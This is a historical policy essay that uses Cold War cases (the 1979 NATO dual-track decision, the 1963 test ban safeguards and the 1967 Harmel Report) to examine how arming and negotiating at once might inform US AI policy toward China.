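# NATO's 1979 dual-track decision and other Cold War hedges as precedents for AI policy toward China

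## What it means to arm and negotiate at once

On 12 December 1979, NATO's foreign and defense ministers met in Brussels and agreed to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Europe while backing a US offer to negotiate limits on missiles of that class with the Soviet Union (NATO, 1979). This became known as the dual-track decision. It was the most explicit of several Cold War cases in which the United States and its allies armed and negotiated at the same time because they could not tell what Moscow intended.

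A similar doubt now hangs over US policy toward China, and it predates the contest over artificial intelligence (AI). The 2006 US National Security Strategy, quoted by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, promised to encourage China to choose well "while we hedge against other possibilities". A year later, *China on the March* (Carter and Perry 2007), by one future and one former US secretary of defense, asked whether China would be a friend or a foe in twenty years. The technology at stake has since changed. Leading US companies have warned that humans could soon lose control of advanced AI models, and calls for an agreement with Beijing have multiplied. The Council on Foreign Relations published *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* in September 2026, as the two countries' presidents met in Washington. In it, the former US arms control official Chris McGuire drew on Cold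 War treaties to argue that such an agreement was exceedingly unlikely for now. Washington does not know whether Beijing would accept limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to reduce a shared danger or to catch up, and Beijing has reason to wonder the same about Washington.

### Choosing before the rival's intentions are known

A government can often count a rival's missiles, but it can't be sure of the rival's intentions. A rival that proposes mutual limits may want a cheaper and safer standoff, or it may want the other side to slow down while it pulls ahead. Its diplomats would say much the same things in both cases. Waiting for proof is also risky, because weapons take years to build. The missiles that NATO chose in 1979 did not begin to arrive until 1983. So the government has to choose a policy before it knows what the rival wants.

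A state unsure of its rival's intentions may treat a sincere rival as hostile and pay for an arms race that neither side wanted, or trust a hostile rival and discover the mistake late, from a weaker position.

A hedge is a policy that aims at an acceptable result whether or not the rival is sincere. It has an arming track, which builds or keeps military or technological strength, and a negotiating track, which offers the rival mutual limits. The tracks can overlap. Carter and Perry counted regular contacts between the US and Chinese armed forces as part of both, since officers who know each other are less likely to misjudge a crisis.

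A small example with invented scores makes the logic easier to see. Higher is better for the government that has to choose.

| Policy | Rival sincere | Rival insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Arm only | 3 | 4 |
| Restrain only | 9 | 0 |
| Hedge | 7 | 3 |

Restraint works very well with a sincere rival and disastrously with an insincere one. Arming alone is mediocre either way. Arming while negotiating scores two points lower than restraint if the rival is sincere, because the government has bought weapons it did not need and has probably created some suspicion. If the rival is insincere, it scores one point lower than arming alone, because the government spent time and effort on talks that led nowhere.

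Let *p* be the chance that the rival is sincere. The expected score of each policy is the score in each column multiplied by the chance of that column, and then added up:

- Arm only: 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − *p*
- Restrain only: 9*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 9*p*
- Hedge: 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 4*p*

The hedge beats arming alone when 3 + 4*p* is greater than 4 − *p*, or when *p* is above 0.2. It beats restraint when 3 + 4*p* is greater than 9*p*, or when *p* is below 0.6, so it is the best of the three between those values. At *p* = 0.4, the hedge scores 4.6 and the other two score 3.6 each. A government that is nearly sure about its rival, either way, does better with one of the simpler policies.

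These numbers only illustrate the logic. Nobody has measured such scores for a Cold War decision or for an AI policy, and changing them changes the result. For example, if the arming track damaged the talks, so that the hedge scored 5 instead of 7 with a sincere rival, the range in which the hedge is the best choice would shrink to between about 0.33 and 0.43.

The hedge does not have the highest score in either column of the table, so once the rival's intentions are known, a critic can always correctly point to another policy that would have done better. That does not make the hedge a mistake, since nobody could have known in advance which column would apply. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper 2025), a study of US nuclear policy toward Russia and China, describes a similar set of options for Washington today: accept relative weakness, seek superiority, or combine limited arming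 with an ambitious treaty offer as a middle path.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that *p* is a fixed fact about the rival. "Hedging is contagious," Carter and Perry warned. Chinese military planners cannot predict the future either, so they prepare for the worst, and to Washington those preparations look like the behavior the hedge was meant to guard against. On this view, a hedge can make the good outcome less likely. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* reaches a result more favorable to hedging, using a formal model of a declining state that faces a rising one. If the declining state only rewards friendly behavior, a hostile rising state has a strong incentive to fake it. Limited containment reduces what that state gains by faking, so friendly behavior that continues anyway is better evidence of good intentions. The drawback is that states with compatible goals end up competing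 to some degree.

### What the arming track is for

An arming track can serve as insurance, as a bargaining chip, or as reassurance for allies and legislators. Governments tend to claim all three purposes at once, which makes it harder to judge later whether the policy worked.

Insurance limits the harm if the talks fail or the other side cheats. The clearest Cold War examples are safeguards, unilateral measures that a state takes alongside a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* traces them to 1963, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, worried that a partial ban on nuclear tests would bring on "euphoria" and cause the country to drop its guard. They made their support conditional on four safeguards, including keeping the facilities needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly. This kind of insurance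 need not involve new weapons. Cooper now proposes similar "contingency-only" preparations, which the United States would use if Russia broke out of existing force levels or China approached parity (rough equality of strategic strength) without slowing its buildup.

A bargaining chip is a weapon or program that a government pursues partly so that it can trade it away. Cooper defends bargaining chips on the grounds that a rival that is ahead, or catching up fast, has no reason to accept limits until it sees that it may lose the race or at best tie. He compares a government that pleads for arms control to a homeowner who lets the buyer's agent know how badly they need to sell. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, is doubtful because a weapon cannot both demonstrate a firm commitment and be expendable. Also, if the program has so little support at home that it may be cancelled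 anyway, the rival can wait for its cancellation without conceding anything. Woolf suspects that Soviet leaders discounted one American missile defense system for that reason.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that successive US administrations paired their treaties with new weapons to reassure allies that America would still defend them and skeptics at home that the treaties were safe. The military value of the new weapons was open to dispute, but President Richard Nixon told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter". An ally that lost faith in the American promise might build its own nuclear weapons. The safeguards that accompanied the 1963 test ban treaty were designed as insurance, but they also helped win over the Republican leader in the Senate, which then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

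These purposes require different actions once the rival agrees to a deal. An arms program meant as a bargaining chip should then be given up, while one meant as insurance should stay, perhaps for as long as the treaty lasts. One meant as reassurance has to continue until the allies or the senators stop being nervous, which may never happen. NATO's 1979 communiqué combined several purposes. The ministers wrote that a commitment to deploy was necessary to defend the alliance, to respond credibly to Soviet missiles, and to serve as "the foundation for the pursuit of serious negotiations". They added that they would re-examine how many missiles they needed in light of what the talks achieved, which left open how much of the program they would give up in a deal.

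### Deterrence, arms control and verification

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by making the likely harm to it outweigh any gain. Defense Priorities, a US think tank, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in separating it from compellence, which tries to make a rival change what it is already doing. A hedge meant as insurance needs only to deter, but one meant as a bargaining chip has to compel, because it succeeds only if the rival gives something up. Compelling is harder, so a program that works as insurance may fail as a bargaining chip. The United States had also promised to deter attacks on its allies, at the risk of Soviet retaliation against American cities, and much of the argument over missiles in Europe was about whether anyone believed that promise.

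Arms control is broader than disarmament. Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely used definition in 1961, which Michael Krepon reprints in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). They saw arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. Enemies compete, but they also share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. This definition does not require fewer weapons, and *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, leaves open whether armament levels would fall. Krepon also recalls the strategist Donald Brennan's stricter test, that arms control should reduce the hazards of existing armament policies by more than the risk the controls themselves introduce. Safeguards are one way to keep that added risk small.

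Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. President Ronald Reagan's maxim was "trust but verify", and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) explains that cheating undermines a treaty and harms the security of everyone in it. A state can send inspectors, or it can use national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence that work without entering the other's territory. Soviet leaders disliked inspectors, which limited what the early treaties could cover. In 1963, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. McGuire describes the 1987 missile treaty as the first major one to rest on binding and intrusive checks. Good verification also makes an agreement less risky to enter, because a government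 that learns of cheating early loses less by having trusted the other side.

### Chronology

The entries for 1972, 1983 and 1987 rely on Cameron and Woolf.

- 1963: The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Washington adopts the four safeguards.
- 1967: NATO adopts the Harmel Report, which joins military defense to détente, the easing of East-West tension.
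- 1972: Washington and Moscow sign a treaty that limits missile defenses and a five-year agreement that freezes the number of launchers for long-range missiles.
- 1979: NATO takes the dual-track decision.
- 1983: The first of the new US missiles arrive in Europe and the Soviet Union walks out of the talks. Around this time some Soviet officials may have feared a surprise Western nuclear attack, an episode known as the war scare.
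- 1987: Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty, which eliminates both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

### What kinds of record exist, and how far precedent can go

The kind of evidence available differs for each of these episodes. For the 1963 safeguards, the useful documents are budgets and readiness reports, which show whether the government kept funding what it had promised but give little evidence of whether Moscow noticed. For the treaties of the 1970s, there are compliance findings, in which one government sets out its suspicions of another, often based on intelligence it will not publish in full. The main evidence on the war scare is intelligence and military files, which record what agencies collected and believed. That may differ from what the other side's leaders feared. The best evidence on why the Soviet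 Union signed in 1987 comes from its leaders' own archives. Even minutes of closed meetings need careful reading, because people in meetings exaggerate to persuade each other.

More archival research cannot remove the limits of reasoning from precedent. The cases are few, and they are not independent, because they all involve the same two rivals and the same kind of weapon, and later negotiators had studied the earlier rounds. A pattern across half a dozen such episodes could easily be a coincidence or specific to the Soviet Union.

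Woolf complains that believers in bargaining from strength start with a successful treaty and then look backward for the spending that must have caused it. Her example is START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. US defense spending rose by 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, and the START talks made no progress during that rise. Cooper looks at the same buildup and notes that events followed the course the Reagan administration had laid out for Congress when it asked for the money. Both descriptions are accurate, but the sequence of events alone can't show whether the buildup led to the treaty, because nobody can rerun the 1980s without it. Woolf acknowledges the same problem with the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, since nobody can rerun those talks with a United States that hadn't first funded its own defense system. Cooper calls the evidence for his view circumstantial. Cameron,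 who is more sympathetic than Woolf to combining new weapons with treaties, cautions that the strategy looks far clearer in hindsight than it did at the time.

Access to the evidence is also lopsided. Cooper relies in part on interviews with former American officials, several of whom insist that the missile deployments brought the Soviet Union back to the negotiating table. These officials were well placed to see how Soviet negotiators behaved before and after the deployments, but they were not present when the leadership in Moscow decided what those negotiators could offer. Even one good set of Soviet minutes would be better evidence of how that decision was made than the officials' confidence.

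## The 1963 test ban safeguards in budgets and readiness reports

The United States had already paused nuclear testing before the 1963 treaty, and its weapons scientists remembered how that pause ended. On 22 August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the country would stop testing for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a permanent ban with the Soviet Union and Britain. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for the talks but did not promise to stop testing. After a few last Soviet explosions in early November, neither superpower tested for almost three years, though the moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors.

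Both governments were under pressure to end the testing moratorium. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of declassified documents, describes a Pentagon that constantly pressed for new tests and a Soviet military that wanted the same. Khrushchev resumed testing first, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. The Soviet Union set off 45 explosions in 65 days, including 14 that exceeded a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT) and the largest bomb ever exploded. The Soviets had clearly prepared the series while the test ban talks were still going on, and President John F. Kennedy said, "If they fool us twice, it is our fault."

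*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985) is the most detailed history of the American response. William Ogle, a Los Alamos physicist, had helped run US tests since 1945. In the foreword, John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled that the United States had dismantled most of what it needed for testing in Nevada and the Pacific. Readiness had declined partly through neglect and partly by choice. In January 1960 the Defense Department concluded that it could no longer justify keeping the Pacific proving ground able to resume atmospheric tests within 12 months.

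Underground tests restarted in Nevada only two weeks after the Soviet series began, but the first atmospheric tests in the Pacific did not start until April 1962, partly because Kennedy put them off. In early June, during the Pacific series, a tracking radar lost a missile carrying a nuclear warhead, and controllers destroyed it in flight. Later that month another missile blew up a minute after launch and dropped debris on Johnston Island, the launch site. These failures were not entirely due to the moratorium, since engineers were adapting the Thor missile to a job it was not designed for. Ogle and Foster had also spent their careers in weapons work and wanted the country to stay ready, but the gap of more than seven months between the Soviet and American atmospheric tests does not depend on their judgment.

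### Why the treaty left underground tests alone

The talks that began in 1958 sought a ban on all tests but failed over inspection. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor. New American data then suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva report had assumed. The data turned out to be wrong, but only after they had complicated the negotiations.

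By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over the number of inspections per year. The United States at first wanted 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. It later judged eight to ten sufficient, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev refused all inspections for a time, then hinted at two or three.

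The remaining gap looks small, but the two governments also disagreed about what inspections were for. Eisenhower had hoped inspections would open Soviet society to outside observers, which was close to what Khrushchev feared. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favored inspection were trying to introduce spies, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A state hiding weakness has a reason to refuse inspectors even if it means to keep the agreement. The refusal was therefore weaker evidence of Soviet intentions than many American critics assumed.

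Negotiators avoided the problem by banning only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Khrushchev rejected this limited version until late spring 1963, then became more receptive after Kennedy called for reduced tensions in a speech at American University. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

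Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Burr and Montford judge that the treaty would have been doomed if the Joint Chiefs of Staff had testified against it. As late as April, the Chiefs had argued that only testing in all environments could keep the United States ahead. *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, written a week after the signing, sets out their new position, which was then secret.

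The Chiefs began with four criteria. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important technical lead that the treaty would stop the United States from overcoming. Successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance. Withdrawal must be simple and quick. If the treaty did not fully meet the first two criteria, it must offer enough other advantages to make up for that.

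The treaty did not fully meet these standards. The Chiefs believed it would preserve the Soviet Union's lead in very powerful bombs, while Soviet scientists could probably catch up in small weapons by testing underground. The Chiefs accepted this imbalance because they had never attached much importance to the very largest weapons. They also expected political gains, since the treaty might widen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

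The Joint Chiefs were surprisingly relaxed about cheating. They assumed that the Soviet Union would test in secret wherever it could do so safely. But secret tests in space would be difficult and expensive, and the United States would probably detect tests elsewhere, depending on their size. The Chiefs considered the possible Soviet gains from cheating "a relatively minor factor" in the military balance, provided that the United States kept up adequate safeguards. They worried more that the Soviet Union would suddenly withdraw and begin a long series of atmospheric tests, as in 1961. Their most serious reservation was that the treaty might create "euphoria" at home and among the allies.

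They proposed four safeguards, which officials have referred to by letter ever since:

- **Safeguard A:** a broad and continuing program of underground tests to improve US weapons.
- **Safeguard B:** modern weapons laboratories with research interesting enough to keep good scientists.
- **Safeguard C:** the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly.
- **Safeguard D:** better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

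Safeguard D addressed secret cheating, and Safeguard C addressed a sudden exit from the treaty. Safeguards A and B protected against euphoria by committing the country to steady work that it might otherwise neglect.

Senators asked how anyone would know whether the government was keeping these promises. On 23 August the Chiefs answered with a set of standards, which appear in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a closed congressional hearing. For A and B, they said only that the test program should be "vigorous" and the research "broad and forward-looking". C, the readiness promise, was the easiest for later officials to check because the Chiefs set timelines for it. After a decision to resume, the United States should be able to test weapons from its stockpile in about two months, new designs in about three,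 and the effects of nuclear explosions on military equipment in about six.

### Kennedy's letter and the first budget

The Senate's party leaders, Democrat Mike Mansfield and Republican Everett Dirksen, suggested to Kennedy that a clear restatement would calm their colleagues. In a letter of 10 September, the president gave them "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on eight points. They covered all four safeguards and some matters with little connection to testing, such as Soviet troops in Cuba and the status of East Germany. The Congressional Research Service regards the letter as instrumental in winning over Dirksen. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September with 14 votes more than it needed.

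Five weeks later the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that developed and tested US nuclear weapons, asked Congress to authorize new buildings for the safeguards. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, also explained how the commission was changing its budget for weapons testing in the 1964 fiscal year, in millions of dollars:

| Purpose | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Underground tests and related laboratory work | 88.0 | 130.6 |
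| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests | 6.0 | 73.2 |
| Total | 94.0 | 203.8 |

Spending on underground tests rose by almost half, and spending on readiness rose twelvefold. The AEC found the money by trimming other programs and using funds left over from the year before. Seaborg expected the readiness program to cost the AEC about $121 million over 20 months, then $20 million to $25 million a year to maintain. The Defense Department planned to spend another $42 million on Johnston Island, mostly on dredging and landfill to enlarge it.

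Representative Craig Hosmer, a California Republican, did not think this was enough. He estimated that all four safeguards would need about $1 billion for equipment and buildings, and $250 million a year after that. He also pointed out that two agencies shared the work, and said he knew of nobody in overall charge.

The hearing also shows that some of the money the AEC counted toward the safeguards went to things the laboratories had wanted before the treaty, so the budget figures need some care. The AEC requested $17.9 million for 12 building projects, including a cafeteria extension at Livermore and an occupational health laboratory at Los Alamos. Los Alamos had wanted the health laboratory for years, but the government's budget office had struck it out. Hosmer asked why the objections had suddenly disappeared. General A. W. Betts, who headed the AEC's military division, replied that the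 country had decided to improve the laboratories to show their staff that "weapons work is still important". That was a fair reading of safeguard B, which was partly about morale.

### How readiness faded

The effort to stay ready to resume testing began well, and similar readiness would be an obvious safeguard for a limit on AI development. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities, FY-1971* (1970), an internal guide to the program, records that in 1965 the United States met the two-month standard for bombs dropped from aircraft and for some missile launches. According to Sandia National Laboratories, which designed much of the equipment, the government held a full-scale exercise in the Pacific every year from 1964 to 1968. Bombers dropped test vehicles carrying instruments instead of nuclear weapons, and the 1967 task force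 had 971 members. Between exercises, scientists used the program's flying laboratories to study solar eclipses and the northern lights, which kept the crews in practice.

In October 1968 the government adopted a revised plan, the National Nuclear Test Readiness Program. It shifted the emphasis from dropping bombs to high-altitude tests of warheads, chiefly for missile defense. The first tests would take place two months after an order to resume testing, and the last after 24 months.

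This plan lasted a year. In October 1969 the AEC and the Defense Department cut the program's funding and accepted a slower response, citing technical reasons and budget pressure. They ended the joint exercises, halved contractor support, and stopped maintaining the stock of rockets for sampling radioactive clouds. They would buy new instruments only after a decision to resume testing. By September 1970 the AEC had disposed of its construction equipment on Johnston Island and in Hawaii and had lent buildings to other agencies, including the Post Office, with the right to take them back. Planners now expected to need five to six months for the first tests of new designs and 12 to 14 months for high-altitude tests of Spartan, a missile-defense weapon. These times were roughly double the closest targets from 1963, which were three months and six months. The full two-month standard had lasted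 about four years.

The later records are harder to reconcile. According to Sandia's history, the government severely curtailed the program in 1974 and ended it in 1975, after the Air Force withdrew its support and President Gerald Ford deleted the word "promptly" from safeguard C. The Congressional Research Service dates Ford's decision to January 1976 and gives the new wording, which promised only "the basic capability" to resume atmospheric tests. Yet according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980), the Chiefs rated support for safeguard C as adequate, and support for A and B as only marginally adequate, in a July 1977 status report to the defense secretary. The report covered July 1975 to September 1976. A censor has removed the *Summary*'s next passage, which probably dealt with safeguard D.

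So the safeguard whose program had just ended received the best mark. The most likely explanation is that the Chiefs were applying Ford's weaker standard, which a much smaller effort could meet, although the summary does not say so. They also had a reason to rate the laboratories more harshly, because they used the same report to recommend more money for them. A rating of "adequate" means little unless the reader knows what the government was promising at the time, and that promise had changed halfway through the period under review.

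In 1985 Foster wrote that underground testing preserved only a small fraction of what the country would need for atmospheric tests. In 1993 Congress barred any spending on the ability to test in the atmosphere, and its negotiators stated that the country no longer needed that ability.

Underground testing fared much better, probably because it produced something useful every year. Readiness to resume atmospheric tests would be useful only if the treaty collapsed, and its cost became harder to defend each year the treaty held. The Chiefs had worried in 1963 that the country would lose interest, and in the case of safeguard C it did. The cuts may still have been reasonable. The Congressional Research Service notes that progress in underground testing had made atmospheric tests less important, and that a return to them would probably have been unpopular.

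These American files cannot establish whether readiness deterred the Soviet Union from cheating. Moscow did not resume atmospheric testing, either while the United States could respond within two months or after the United States had lost that ability. This is weak evidence that something other than American readiness held Moscow back, at least from the 1970s on. The evidence is weak because the details of the 1969 cuts were in classified papers, and Soviet leaders may not have known how far American readiness had fallen.

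Other explanations are at least as plausible. In August 1963 the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, told the Senate that Moscow would be less tempted to test secretly because it could test legally underground. He added that Soviet planners could never be sure how small a test had to be to escape detection. Both reasons would have applied even if the United States had not dredged the harbor at Johnston Island.

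### A treaty bought with more underground tests

One judgment of the safeguards is that they made restraint politically possible. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which Burr and Montford count as a significant success for public health. They cite a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Kennedy could hardly have secured the treaty over the Joint Chiefs' opposition, and the safeguards were their condition for supporting it.

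The other judgment is that the safeguards secured a modest treaty but led to a faster arms race underground. Burr and Montford also write that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The United States conducted more than 700 such tests between the signing of the treaty and September 1992. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said that without the tests since 1963 the country's newest missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets.

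The case that the safeguards made restraint possible is stronger for 1963 itself. A ban on all tests had already failed over inspections before the Chiefs wrote their list, so the safeguards were not what prevented it. The realistic alternative was probably no treaty, and without one the two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 alone. Some of the new spending on underground tests also replaced work that would otherwise have taken place in the open air. The Chiefs had asked for an underground program that met as many of the aims of unrestricted testing as it could.

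The criticism has more force for the years that followed. Under Safeguard A, the president had promised to carry out the underground testing that the treaty only permitted. In March 1977, as President Jimmy Carter's administration reviewed its options for a comprehensive ban, the Chiefs cited the 1963 safeguards to argue that an "aggressive" underground program was essential. The following year they told the defense secretary that they could not support a ban that didn't allow the tests they considered necessary. They had opposed limits on testing long before 1963 and might have opposed this ban anyway, but they were now using safeguards designed to make one agreement safe as an argument against the next.

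### The safeguards after the Cold War

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and in 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. President Bill Clinton tried to repeat Kennedy's method by attaching six safeguards. Most resembled those of 1963, including strong laboratories, better monitoring and a basic ability to resume testing. The original Safeguard A relied on underground tests, which the new treaty would also ban, so Clinton replaced it with stockpile stewardship, a research program to keep existing weapons reliable without exploding them. He also added that the president would be ready to withdraw from the treaty and test if officials could no longer vouch for the safety and reliability of an important weapon type.

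When the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty reached the Senate in 1999, Senator Joseph Biden wanted to write the safeguards into the resolution of approval. He argued that this would bind later presidents, which a president's promises could not do. Ford's change to safeguard C had shown how easily a later president could narrow such a promise. The Senate adopted the conditions without objection, and even Jesse Helms, a leader of the treaty's opponents, said he had no problem with them. The Senate then rejected the treaty, which received 48 of the 67 votes it needed.

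The safeguards failed to win votes in 1999 because they could no longer include nuclear testing, which skeptics wanted most. In 1963, a senator who worried about the quality of American weapons could vote for the treaty knowing that scientists would go on testing them underground. The treaty before the Senate in 1999 banned underground tests too, and its opponents mainly argued that only explosions could prove that a weapon worked. They also argued that other countries could test in secret.

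By 2009, when President Barack Obama promised to seek approval of the treaty again, the two sides were also arguing over the record of earlier safeguards. Supporters of the treaty cited the $68.9 billion that Congress had appropriated for stockpile stewardship from 1996 to 2008, while opponents cited shortages of money at the laboratories. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, spoke of a "serious brain drain" of weapons designers. The Congressional Research Service attributed much of this disagreement to the safeguards' vague wording, which did not say in detail how the government should carry them out, so nobody could measure its progress. As one remedy, it reported a proposal by Barry Hannah, who had overseen work on a Navy warhead, for an annual rehearsal in which crews would prepare a shaft, lower a dummy device with its instruments, and seal the hole.

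A rehearsal like that would be better evidence of readiness than a budget line, but foreign observers might take it for preparation for a real test. They had new reason to wonder in late October 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground explosions, and the Senate had never approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would. Kennedy had presented the work on Johnston Island as preparation for an "unhappy eventuality" that would arise only through Soviet action. Trump made his announcement without a finding that any country had broken the 1963 treaty, which made it harder for Moscow and Beijing to know how to keep the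 United States from testing.

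## The 1967 Harmel Report and NATO's doctrine of defense plus détente

In 1967 NATO needed a policy toward the Soviet Union that fifteen governments could accept, though they disagreed about Soviet intentions. On 14 December their ministers approved a short paper on the alliance's future tasks, usually called the Harmel Report after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister who had proposed it. The Harmel Report made hedging the alliance's declared doctrine. The allies would stay strong enough to deter an attack and would use that security to seek better relations with the East.

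### Why NATO wanted a second purpose

On 7 March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told President Lyndon Johnson that France was withdrawing its forces from NATO's integrated command, and that all foreign troops and bases in France must come under French command. France stayed in the alliance, but NATO's headquarters had to move from Paris to Brussels. According to the U.S. State Department, many observers concluded that de Gaulle no longer thought the Soviet threat was serious enough to justify the old arrangements.

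The timing made this more alarming, because the North Atlantic Treaty allowed any member to leave from 1969, once it had been in force for twenty years. NATO's *Harmel Report* (2022), the alliance's own history of the episode, calls the fear that NATO would then disappear unjustified, because one country's departure would not have ended the treaty. Governments also worried about their voters. The CIA's *The Harmel Study* (1967), a secret memorandum finished a week before the ministers approved the 1967 report, described a wish to "resell" the alliance to European electorates. No government questioned that NATO was still needed as a deterrent, but many thought the public, especially young people, no longer understood why. They therefore looked for a second justification in the management of détente.

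Since 1955 West Germany had refused diplomatic relations with countries that recognized East Germany, and it treated German reunification as a precondition for détente. *The divide* (Rynning, 2017), which draws on NATO's declassified files, explains that by the mid-1960s this policy made West Germany look like the obstacle to progress. A new coalition under Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger began to relax the policy and opened relations with Romania in January 1967. Macintyre, in *Britain, Germany and the Harmel report*, adds that the West Germans saw the NATO study as a chance to reinforce this opening to the East (*Ostpolitik*) and to keep the German question at the center of any European settlement.

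### Two functions in seventeen paragraphs

NATO's *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967) set out the doctrine in its fifth paragraph. The alliance's first function was to maintain "adequate military strength and political solidarity" to deter aggression and to defend its members if deterrence failed. This would create a climate of stability and confidence in which the alliance could carry out its second function, seeking a more stable relationship with the East so that the two sides could settle their political disputes. The report's best-known sentence follows: "Military security and a policy of détente are not contradictory but complementary."

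The ministers called collective defense the "necessary condition" for relaxing tensions, presumably because governments that feel safe can risk making concessions. They did not explain how détente would help defense in turn. The CIA memorandum suggests that it would help because voters would more willingly support an alliance that was visibly working for peace, an argument that would have looked awkward in a public document.

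Historians still disagree about whether defense or détente mattered more. Kaplan (2007) reads the report as the smaller members' demand that the two count equally. Rynning thinks it put defense first. The wording supports Rynning on the order, since it makes détente depend on defense. But the ministers did not say how much strength was "adequate", so people who wanted smaller armies and people who wanted larger ones could both accept the word.

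The Harmel Report was also unclear about timing. Its fifth paragraph said that instability in Europe "still precludes" a balanced reduction of forces, but its thirteenth promised more intensive study of such reductions. It did not say what would have to change before the studies could lead to an offer. Its clearest limit on détente was that it "must not be allowed to split the Alliance", a condition that depended on how the allies behaved toward each other, not on Soviet conduct.

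### What the drafters disagreed about

NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, divided the study among four groups. Each group's rapporteur was personally responsible for its paper, which did not commit anyone else. The Scandinavians objected to having a West German as the only rapporteur on East-West relations, so a British diplomat shared the job.

In that group, Norway, Denmark, Britain and Canada wanted NATO itself to develop proposals for a settlement with the Soviet Union. The West Germans, with strong French support, preferred to deal with the East bilaterally. The final report accommodates both positions by stating that most contacts were bilateral and that certain subjects required a multilateral solution. According to Rynning, the West Germans also resisted gradual détente, in which small agreements may lead to large ones. Kiesinger saw détente as the quality of a new European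 order, and wanted NATO to stand firm until that order was available.

Paul-Henri Spaak, a former secretary general, wrote the paper on relations among the allies. He called for a "common policy" on current issues and warned that communism had given up none of its aims. The French objected vehemently, and the Danes and Canadians backed them, but Spaak would not change his text. The American rapporteur, Foy Kohler, met less opposition to his paper on defense. He proposed that NATO explore mutual force reductions and set up a permanent committee on arms control. Only France opposed the committee, although the Norwegians and Danes complained mildly that Kohler had underrated the prospects for détente.

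Washington also had detailed aims for the report, which somewhat qualifies Kaplan's description of it as the voice of the smaller nations. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1967) shows that Washington wanted a short public document "designed for maximum public impact" and at least one definite proposal from each group. It favored closer cooperation among the European members but did not want to be seen pushing the idea, so it told its representatives to encourage Belgium or another country to propose it.

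The French disliked almost all of this. They feared that a study of NATO's future would bind them to common policies. In October their representative, Roger Seydoux, refused to accept a 16-page summary of the four papers even as a starting point for discussion. In early November the West Germans worked out a compromise with the French, but Seydoux canceled it after de Gaulle discussed the matter with his foreign minister. On 22 November the representatives spent 12 hours agreeing on a draft, which left the ministers to choose between alternative wordings.

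The other fourteen members gave up several parts of that draft to keep France. They had wanted to write that the way to peace was "not to dissolve existing groupings", an obvious reply to de Gaulle. The final version drops that phrase and says that peace rests on using the alliance constructively in the interest of détente. It also replaces Spaak's common policy with a statement that allies "are not obliged to subordinate their policies to collective decision", and omits Kohler's permanent committee.

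France signed because, according to Rynning, neither it nor West Germany had a good alternative left, since de Gaulle had done too much to promote détente to oppose it and the West Germans could not risk pursuing it outside a solid alliance. The public saw only the finished compromise. Hansard (1968), the official record of debates, shows that when a member of the British Parliament asked in June 1968 for the four papers to be published, a minister refused because they were confidential.

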